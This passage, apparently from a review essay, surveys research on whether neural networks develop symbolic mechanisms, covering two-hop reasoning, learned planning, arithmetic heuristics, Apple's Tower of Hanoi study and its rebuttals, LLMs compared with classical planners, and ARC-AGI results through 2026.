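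In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on patterns such as ABA and ABB. They computed the average difference between the activations for ABA and ABB prompts, added it to the activations for new prompts, and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. This flip rate was near 0% after training on 200 different examples and reached 100% at 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it was 5% when training covered two patterns and 95% when it covered ten.

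In one set of experiments, Li and Webb made some words appear only as A and others only as B during training. When every word was restricted this way, the networks still scored almost perfectly on ordinary test prompts, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero, so networks with nearly identical scores used quite different mechanisms. When the words then exchanged roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those with a large enough vocabulary passed, although no word had occurred in its new role during training. This comes close to what Hadley called strong systematicity, though in a language with very little grammar.

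A multilayer perceptron with no attention also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs. This counts against Marcus's 2001 critique, which was directed at that kind of network, but his networks were trained on a handful of examples and this one on 5 million. The flip rate is a fairly weak criterion for symbols. It shows that one direction in the network's activations selects the rule, but not how the network then finds the right word, and Li and Webb say it is still unknown how a perceptron does this. Even their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama and applied the rule by another method.

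### Whether this vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn

Yang and colleagues take their findings to support both sides. The mechanism formed through training, which counts against the claim that designers must build in symbol processing. But the network reasoned abstractly by developing a kind of symbol processing, as those who thought symbols indispensable would have expected. Llama seems to fit the second horn of the 1988 dilemma, where a network succeeds by implementing a symbol system. Vegner and colleagues point out that a clear defeat for Fodor and Pylyshyn would require a network that behaves systematically without having systematic representations.

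The dilemma probably does not cover the cases researchers have found. Griffiths and colleagues expect most networks to fall between implementing a traditional symbol system and having nothing symbolic about them, and they note that philosophers have not settled when one system counts as implementing another. Tags that blur in the middle of a list and roles that retain traces of particular words fit this intermediate description, and no experiment can decide how much a symbol can blur before it stops being a symbol.

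Li and Webb's results are more relevant to the other part of the 1988 argument, about what would make a network systematic other than a modeller's choice. They suggest that sufficiently varied data can make a network systematic, at least for two simple patterns, because memorising what each word usually does is then no longer the easier solution.

### Two-hop questions

All the tasks so far put the relevant facts in the prompt. A harder question is "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model must recall that Dallas is in Texas, then use that fact to recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each fact a hop. Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer, is the bridge.

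In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method replaces parts of the model with a substitute whose units tend to correspond to recognisable concepts, then graphs which units contributed to the answer. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A more direct connection from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut. Circuit tracing describes the substitute, which only approximates the model, and the researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

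Austin and Dallas occur together in many texts, so a model could link them from memory without combining two facts. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained language models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the 693 pairs of facts, the models also trained on the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", both with and without written steps. For the other 243, they trained only on the separate facts, and the two-hop questions served as the test. All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the facts and could usually combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

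Llama 3 8B did better when the facts were less isolated. It could answer some of the questions immediately if the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also answered about 20% correctly when only the first fact was invented (such as a fictional person's favourite programming language) and the second was a real one from its original training (who created that language). This shows that a model can compose facts it learned separately, but 20% is low given that it recalled the first fact more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time.

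Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, proposed an explanation based on where a transformer stores its facts. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so if lower layers identify the bridge (the entity that links the two facts), the second fact must be available in a higher layer. Small transformers trained far beyond the point of fitting their data learned to answer new two-hop questions, with the first hop in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones. But they failed on facts that had never been part of a two-hop question during training, because nothing in training had caused a second copy of those facts to form in the upper layers.

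Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built on this set-up in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. Their eight-layer network could use a fact as the first hop even if that fact had only appeared on its own in training, but it could use a fact as the second hop only if training had included questions that used it that way. Their explanation is that when the network trains on a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output word. The upper layers therefore never learn to look something up from an internal representation of Texas. In support of this, a linear formula reproduced almost exactly what the upper layers did with single facts, but did much worse on two-hop questions.

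This account would also explain why a repair tried by Balesni and colleagues failed. They forced Llama to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but it still could not combine them. They had calculated that if the order of storage were the only problem, accuracy would be around 50% without any repair, because facts spread evenly over the layers would be in the right order about half the time. They too suspect that the model represents the bridge in a form suited to producing a word but not to looking up the next fact. It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), another study of multi-hop questions, examines whether such models follow the order of the layers at all.

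Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem in their small network by giving the bottom four and top four layers the same weights, so that the input in effect passed through one set of layers twice. Every fact was then available in both passes, and the network generalised to all the types of question it had failed. The fix added no symbolic machinery or search.

Current models still show the weakness. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models without a chain of thought, on chains of real facts such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They counted only chains in which the model knew every fact. These are the results for versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron:

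| Facts to combine | Facts in the prompt, under invented names | Facts in memory only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | 94% or more | not above the two-fact scores |
| 4 or more | falling to 29% or less at 6 | 12% or less |

When Detkov and colleagues supplied the facts under their real names, so models could use both the prompt and memory, accuracy on chains of six rose to between 36% and 71%. Having the facts in the prompt does not always help this much. Given a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same three models almost always named a neighbour of a given point correctly, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time.

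Smaller models struggle to combine even two facts given in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences, in which a model must follow a link from one person to another and then retrieve a birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The perfect scores that Detkov and colleagues report on two-fact chains suggest that larger models and more training help, although the tasks also differ.

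In practice, a chain of thought removes much of the difficulty. Once the model has written the bridge, "Texas", that word is part of its input, and the model can recall the capital as if it had been asked for the capital of Texas directly.

### Learned search

Networks can also learn something that resembles the search procedures designers add. The chess program Leela normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the network also plays well alone, choosing each move in a single pass. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network is a transformer with one vector for each square of the board, so they could patch the activations on individual squares. In difficult puzzles, patching the squares involved in the best future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's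 current move. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

Search involves comparing alternative lines of play, not just looking ahead along one. Jenner and colleagues did not establish that the network makes such comparisons, and they chose positions in which looking ahead was likely to matter.

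In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, with no planner and no built-in model of what moves do. The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's activations, for each square, whether the player would later step there and which way a box would move from it. These predictions formed a plan for the level, which the network refined over further steps of computation. When the researchers altered the plan in the activations, the network's moves changed to match. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, much like bidirectional search, an established algorithm.

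*Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network trained on the puzzle game sometimes walks in circles before a difficult sequence of moves, which gives it extra steps of computation. It solves more levels when it is given those steps at the start. The network has learned to use extra computation at test time, which is hard to explain if it only reacts to familiar patterns. But Sokoban has fixed rules and a small grid, and the network practised on an enormous number of levels. The result shows that training can produce planning, but not how often it does so in less constrained settings.

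### Arithmetic by many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced how several language models answer short sums and found an unordered collection of heuristics, but no exact procedure. Many individual neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raise the probability of the answers compatible with it. No one neuron determines the answer, but more of them support the correct number than support its rivals. Together, these heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy.

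Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of units estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The last-digit units are quite general, since they also took part in other tasks that involved adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, but nothing in the graph corresponded to carrying a 1.

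A collection of heuristics can be accurate on numbers like those in training but may fail on longer ones, because new ranges may need new neurons. A short procedure that repeats for each digit does not have this problem. Failure to find such a procedure is weaker evidence than finding one, because researchers can overlook a mechanism they did not think to test for, and a model that uses heuristics for sums might still use roles for ABA patterns.

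When the researchers asked Claude how it had added the two numbers, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. This description came from texts about arithmetic and did not match the circuit-tracing results. If the model writes out the sum column by column, the carried digit becomes part of its input, and the heuristics only have to add one pair of digits at a time.

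## Large language models on puzzles and planning problems of growing size

Researchers can also use a large language model's outputs alone to test whether it follows a general procedure or relies on heuristics. They keep the rule of a task fixed, make the problem larger or change surface details such as the names of objects, and check whether accuracy holds. Renaming should make no difference to a system that applies the rule. A drop in accuracy on larger problems is harder to interpret, because they usually take more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake.

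### Early tests

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a task from dynamic programming, which builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems. In the dynamic programming task, the model receives a list such as 3, 2, 5, 10, 7 and must find the largest possible sum without using two adjacent numbers. The answer here is 15, from 3, 5 and 7, because any choice that includes the 10 gives at most 13. A short procedure solves any such list by going through the numbers once and, at each one, comparing the best total that includes it with the best total that skips it.

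Accuracy fell sharply as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of computation from their training data instead of following a general method, and argued that errors would in any case multiply over long computations. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) retested the list task on newer models, with the procedure in the prompt. Accuracy still fell as the lists grew longer, and the decline matched the curve that a theory of small random errors predicts.

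In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned school mathematics questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Models' scores differed from one set of versions to another and tended to be lower than on the original questions, although the questions required the same reasoning. One possible reason is that the training data included the original questions or close copies of them.

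### Apple's puzzles

Several of the same researchers at Apple then ran the best-known test of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make as large as they liked:

- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs must move from one peg to another, one disc at a time, with a third peg to spare. A disc may never rest on a smaller one.
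- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.
- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks must be rearranged by moving only the top block of a stack.

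The number of moves grows fastest in Tower of Hanoi. To move n discs, the solver moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Five discs need 31 moves and eight need 255.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator rejected any solution containing an illegal move. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt for the models whose limits Shojaee and colleagues report. The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all early examples. As the puzzles grew, every model's accuracy declined and then collapsed to nearly zero. On Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs. Versions of the same models without long chains of thought did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, fell behind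 on medium ones, and also failed on the largest. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, so ignorance of the procedure, which is in many textbooks, was probably not the cause. They got the same result with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, but the procedure they supplied for it tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still has to search, so only the Tower of Hanoi experiment isolates the ability to carry out known steps.

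The number of moves did not predict difficulty across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves. It failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and sometimes made its first error as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and answers in code

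The most widely circulated reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), makes its clearest point about River Crossing. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that n pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Apple had used a three-person boat with six or more pairs, so the models lost marks for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis of this puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though those puzzles can be solved.

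Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows the full solution for 12 discs, which takes about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13. However, eight discs need only about 2,600, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. In the revised reply, he suggests instead that models choose to stop early, citing an answer that said the remaining moves would be left out to avoid making it too long. This may account for some failures, but the moves listed in a shortened answer should still be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues found that in eight-disc puzzles the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50.

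Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy, though from too few trials for a precise estimate. The models evidently knew the procedure. But writing down a well-known algorithm is a different skill from carrying it out, and an interpreter that runs the program is symbolic machinery. Shojaee and colleagues say they excluded such tools to test the models' own reasoning.

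In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismisses Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden joke written by an AI. Lawsen does credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the revised version corrects the original calculation of token limits. Lawsen's objection about impossible puzzles is still right.

### A missing rule or many small errors

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes T moves without error with probability pᵀ. The table applies this formula to Tower of Hanoi.

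| Discs | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% | 66% |

A model that knows the rule but makes one error per thousand moves would therefore usually solve the puzzle with seven discs and almost never with twelve. Another model might have memorised solutions for up to seven discs without knowing the rule. Both would show high accuracy on small puzzles and a collapse on large ones, so we can't tell from the collapse alone which kind of model produced it. Measuring progress in discs also makes it look slower than it is. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete about ten times as many moves, but this adds only about three discs.

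The simplest version of this explanation, a constant error rate per move, does not quite fit Apple's results. At that rate, a model that solved the five-disc puzzle 95% of the time would still solve the eight-disc puzzle about 66% of the time, but the models were close to zero. Their accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers a reason why models fail on longer problems. Its experiments gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they only had to execute the plan. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models completed more steps but still showed this effect, which a chain of thought reduced. This also helps to explain why the models in Apple's study still failed when given the algorithm,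 since they still had to execute it.

*A model of errors in transformers* removed two other complications from Tower of Hanoi. It numbered ten discs at random, so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong, and asked for only the first c moves, so that the solution could get longer without adding discs. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the results again fit the paper's theory of accumulating errors well. This is evidence for the theory, though other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

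*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, with 4 billion parameters, that made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc puzzle and then placed disc 5 on top of disc 3. It kept making illegal moves until move 63, when it reported that it had finished. The correct solution takes 127 moves for seven discs and 63 for six. The model had lost track of the position, but it may also have been imitating the pattern of a shorter solution, so both explanations can apply to a single failure.

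Shojaee and colleagues reject small errors as the main cause, partly because DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they made it always choose the most probable token instead of sampling. This rules out unlucky sampling, but not the possibility that the most probable token is sometimes wrong. River Crossing is better evidence for their view, because a model that solves an 11-move puzzle only 5% of the time must be getting about one move in four wrong, which is too many to call occasional slips.

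When a model makes few errors per step, a system can reduce them by checking each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, which completed Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs in more than a million moves. To have a 90% chance of doing this, a system can make only about one error per ten million moves. MAKER splits the task into single steps and has repeated calls to a language model vote on each one. Its designers supplied the splitting and voting, so the result does not show that a model could do the same alone. It does show that a model can fail in one long run even if it can handle every individual step, because voting can't help a model that usually gets the step wrong.

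### Language models against classical planners

Planning problems are a harder test than Tower of Hanoi because the solver often has to choose among many actions. A classical planner is a symbolic program that takes the starting situation, the goal and a formal description of each action. For instance, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the two cities, and afterwards it is in London. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Because the description is formal, another program can check any proposed plan exactly.

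Researchers can also replace every meaningful name with a made-up one. A planner's results stay the same, but a language model loses whatever help it got from words like "truck" and "drive". In tests from *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocks World problems when the new names were misleading words, and 12 when they were random. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a language model trained for planning scored 0% on renamed problems and tended to answer with actions from the original versions.

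Newer models show that these results no longer hold in general. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new problems in eight areas, including block stacking, deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Some of the new block-stacking problems have hundreds of blocks, compared with at most 5 in PlanBench's Blocks World problems. The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools, while the classical planners had 30 minutes and a single processor core. A revised version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026.

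| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Recognising similar problems from memory does not seem to be what kept Gemini 3.1 Pro's score high. Its chains of thought show that it recognised four of the eight areas from their structure, even without the names. But Corrêa and colleagues found that, in the four areas it never recognised, it lost only 7 of the 141 problems it had solved with ordinary names, compared with 7 of 104 in the areas it did recognise.

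The language models wrote some valid plans of several hundred steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would write a valid plan of that length only about 18% of the time. These long plans are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning models inevitably break down after about a hundred steps, although valid plans can include unnecessary actions.

The planners still need much less computing power, often solving a problem in seconds, while the language models need clusters of specialised chips. Planners and language models also have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about preparing sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Using the best of the three tested planners in each area would solve 253 problems, more than any language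 model did, and including Gemini in the choice would raise the total to 282. Corrêa and colleagues' scores imply that such a combination would beat either approach alone on this set, though they did not build one. This is a good argument that hybrids are useful, but not that networks will always need them.

Any valid plan counted as a solution to these problems, even if a shorter one existed. Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that can guarantee an optimal plan, so they point out that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when one is required.

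### Proposing plans and checking them

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, and his colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help other programs plan. In their proposal, LLM-Modulo, a language model suggests a plan and external verifiers check it. If a verifier finds a fault, the system reports it to the model, which tries again. The verifiers are sound, meaning they never approve a plan that breaks the rules they check. The system may still fail to find a plan, but it can approve an invalid one only if the formal description of the task is wrong.

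How much this helps depends on what the verifier checks. If it only accepts or rejects whole solutions, a model with 99.9% accuracy per move on Tower of Hanoi with 12 discs needs about 140 independent attempts for a 90% chance of success. If the verifier can catch each wrong move as it happens, the model should have to redo only about 4 of the 4,095 moves. A verifier that checks only whether moves are legal would miss legal moves in the wrong direction, but those do not make the puzzle unsolvable.

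Corrêa and colleagues showed that language models can plan, at least on the kinds of problem they tested. There is still reason to use a verifier, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems.

Another arrangement leaves the planning to the symbolic program. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that processes images and text looks for the facts relevant to a household task and writes them into a formal planning problem, which a search program solves. This method succeeded on 94.5 to 99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3 to 97.8% in ALFWorld, two simulated homes, far above the same kinds of model acting directly or using an unconstrained chain of thought. The model does not have to keep track of the state of the house or work out the consequences of each action over a long sequence. The method needs a formal description of what the actions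 do, which is easier to write for a simulated kitchen than for many real tasks.

### A robot that plays Tower of Hanoi

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared a neural system with a hybrid on a simulated robot arm. The arm played Tower of Hanoi with blocks for discs and platforms for pegs. The neural system was π₀, a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The researchers trained one version to play the whole game and another to follow single commands, such as picking up the red block. They gave the second version the steps of a perfect plan, one command at a time. In the hybrid, a classical planner chose the moves and small neural networks controlled the arm.

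| Task | π₀, whole game | π₀, given the plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks, 7 moves | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, 15 moves | 0% | 0% | 78% |

Most of the difference between π₀ and the hybrid on three blocks seems to come from handling the blocks, although Marcus presents these results as a vindication of Apple's paper and as evidence for hybrids. If each system kept its single-move success rate for all seven moves, π₀ would finish 0.87⁷, or 38%, of its games and the hybrid 0.99⁷, or 93%, which is close to their actual scores. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π₀'s failures mainly to inaccurate movements, and the version that received a perfect plan never finished a game. Apple's models had no arm to control, so the two studies observed rather different failures.

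Poor handling does not fully explain the result on four blocks, where the same calculation predicts 12% for π₀ and 86% for the hybrid. Both versions of π₀ tended to repeat the movements for three blocks and take the first block to the right-hand platform when it belonged on the middle one. The version playing the whole game had not been trained on games with four blocks. The other was instructed to use the middle platform but did not. This looks like a failure to recombine familiar commands in a new order.

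The hybrid never saw a complete game in training. It learned from 50 demonstrations of picking up and placing blocks, while π₀ had 300 longer episodes, half of them full three-block games. Training it also took about 80 times less energy. Duggan and colleagues say that nobody wrote the rules of the game into the hybrid, but its designers gave it a good deal of other help:

- People labelled the transitions between states in the demonstrations, and the training data specified which transitions were feasible. A symbolic solver inferred the rules from these.
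- A separately trained detector located each block in three dimensions, and the control networks received only the positions of the blocks relevant to the current action.
- The planner came ready-made, and a user specified the starting position and the goal.

By contrast, the version of π₀ that played the whole game received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi" and had to infer the rules from the demonstrations. Its training also used a default setting meant for a different format of movement data, although Duggan and colleagues report that turning the setting off did not change the overall pattern.

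More demonstrations might not have closed the gap. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), which introduced the method behind the hybrid, the competing systems failed Tower of Hanoi completely even after 500 full demonstrations. But a general model can do much of the planning. When Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the starting position and the goal, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans.

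Marcus himself notes that the hybrid is purpose-built and says he would prefer a general system that could work out what each task requires. The experiment also does not show how much of the hybrid's advantage came from the planner. Giving π₀ the plan did not help it, but Duggan and colleagues did not test π₀ with both the plan and the hybrid's information about where the blocks were.

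## The ARC-AGI puzzles, attempted by neural, symbolic and mixed systems

In ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a system has to discover the rules, whereas in Tower of Hanoi and planning problems the rules are given at the start. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced these puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system handles unfamiliar problems. Neural, symbolic and mixed systems have all attempted the puzzles, which therefore allow a more direct comparison than most benchmarks.

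### The puzzles and Chollet's argument

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must infer the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) explains that no two puzzles have the same rule, but all the rules use concepts nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting, and same and different.

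Suppose the first input grid in a puzzle contains three blue shapes, made of 2, 3 and 6 cells. In the paired output grid, the shape with 6 cells is red and nothing else has changed. This shape is both the largest and the lowest in the grid, so the rule could be to recolour either the largest shape or the lowest one. In the second pair, the largest shape is at the top and again turns red, so the rule is to recolour the largest. The test grid has five blue shapes, the largest of them bigger than any in the examples, and the solver must produce the whole grid with that shape in red. A program for this puzzle needs only three steps: find the connected blue shapes, pick the one with the most cells, and recolour it.

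ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, tests compositional generalisation more directly. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. For example, a coloured cell in the corner might determine the new colour of the largest shape. Case and Danger report that most people can still solve most of the puzzles, and that the median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

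Chollet's argument starts from the fact that a puzzle provides only two to six examples. That is far too few to train an ordinary network, but a short program can fit them exactly. A computer can look for that program by trying combinations of basic operations, but with 100 operations there are ten billion programs of five steps. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, concluded that deep learning was not enough and that it should guide program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces given examples. A network that narrowed each step to five plausible operations would leave only 3,125 programs, few enough to test them all. The network would learn which operations to try, within a search and an interpreter added by the designers.

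### Programs, extra training and loops

The winning entries in the first ARC contest, in 2020, used program search without learned guidance. According to Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026*, people wrote the basic operations by hand and a computer enumerated combinations of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt tried an approach close to Chollet's proposal. He had a language model write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and used those that gave the right grids. The language model had learned to write plausible programs, and Greenblatt added the sampling and checking. The check is weaker than a proof checker, because a wrong program, such as one that colours the lowest shape, would pass if the examples didn't rule it out.

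Jeremy Berman improved on this by evolving programs, using the best from each round to produce the next (*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*). His later system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, replaced Python with English. The language model Grok-4 writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle. If none is perfect, it revises the best five separately, then writes five more that draw on the best so far. This system still uses added search, but it depends less on symbolic machinery than its predecessor because a network now interprets the instructions.

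Other entrants trained the network further on each test puzzle. They turned a handful of examples into many by rotating the grids or exchanging colours, then adjusted the weights on these before answering. Exchanging colours teaches the network that the rule does not usually depend on which colour fills which role, the same sort of knowledge that Lake and Baroni's shuffled word meanings convey. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet and colleagues (2025) credit the big improvement in the 2024 contest to methods that adapt to each puzzle, whether by search or by extra training. The transformer described in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of training with a compact encoding of the grids and built-in assumptions about their structure.

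ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists two papers on very small networks among the prize-winning papers of its 2025 contest. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a typical large language model, and refines its answer by repeatedly passing it through the same layers. CompressARC starts with random weights and trains on a single puzzle, with no pretraining. Another winner, SOAR, uses a language model to evolve programs, then trains the model on the results of that search.

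| System | Learned | Added | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the 2020 contest | Nothing | Operations and program search | Around 20% or less | – |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Writing programs | Sampling, interpreter and check | 43% | – |
| SOAR, 2025 | Writing and improving programs | Evolutionary search and interpreter | 52% | – |
| The ARChitects, 2024 | Weights, adjusted for each puzzle | The extra training | 53.5% | – |
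| CompressARC, 2025 | Weights, from one puzzle at a time | The training procedure | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Weights | A fixed loop | About 45% | About 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 reasoning model | Weights, including how to write a chain of thought | None known | 97.5% | 92.5% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some secret, so small differences mean little. Still, program search and extra training reached similar scores on ARC-AGI-1, which makes it hard to argue that an explicit program was essential. Tiny Recursive Model adds a loop to the architecture, but the loop doesn't use symbols or compare alternatives.

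Using a symbolic program does not guarantee success either. The solver in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, which combines learned-style intuitions with a custom programming language, scored 3.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Two programmers spent three months trying to extend SOAR's approach to ARC-AGI-2 and reached 1.67%, according to *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*.

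The approaches differ more clearly in cost. The winner of the 2025 contest worked within a budget of about $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* puts the cost of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at $4,500 per puzzle and the cost of GPT-5.2, about a year later, at $12. Reasoning models got the best scores, but for most of this period they used far more computation than the specialised systems.

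### From 3% to 95% on ARC-AGI-2

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24.0% |
| February 2026 | Johan Land's search system | 72.9% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

NVARC is a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, which reports that the team's entry used a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. Land's system, which searches for answers with existing language models, briefly led before Google's Deep Think overtook it the same month. The two most recent scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists November 2026 scores of 94.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

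Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a 350-line program that gives a language model a code interpreter, so it can write and run code while it works on a puzzle. The company reports that this raised GPT-5.2's score on the public puzzles by 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20, and that Opus 4.6 reached 85.28% with it. Comparing the same model with and without the interpreter can show what the added machinery contributes. But five months later GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded 85% on ARC Prize's own test, so the interpreter's benefit to earlier models is weak evidence about whether later models will need it.

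These results do not prove that the newest models work without added search, because a company can generate several answers behind its interface and show outside testers only the best one.

### A solver with no neural network

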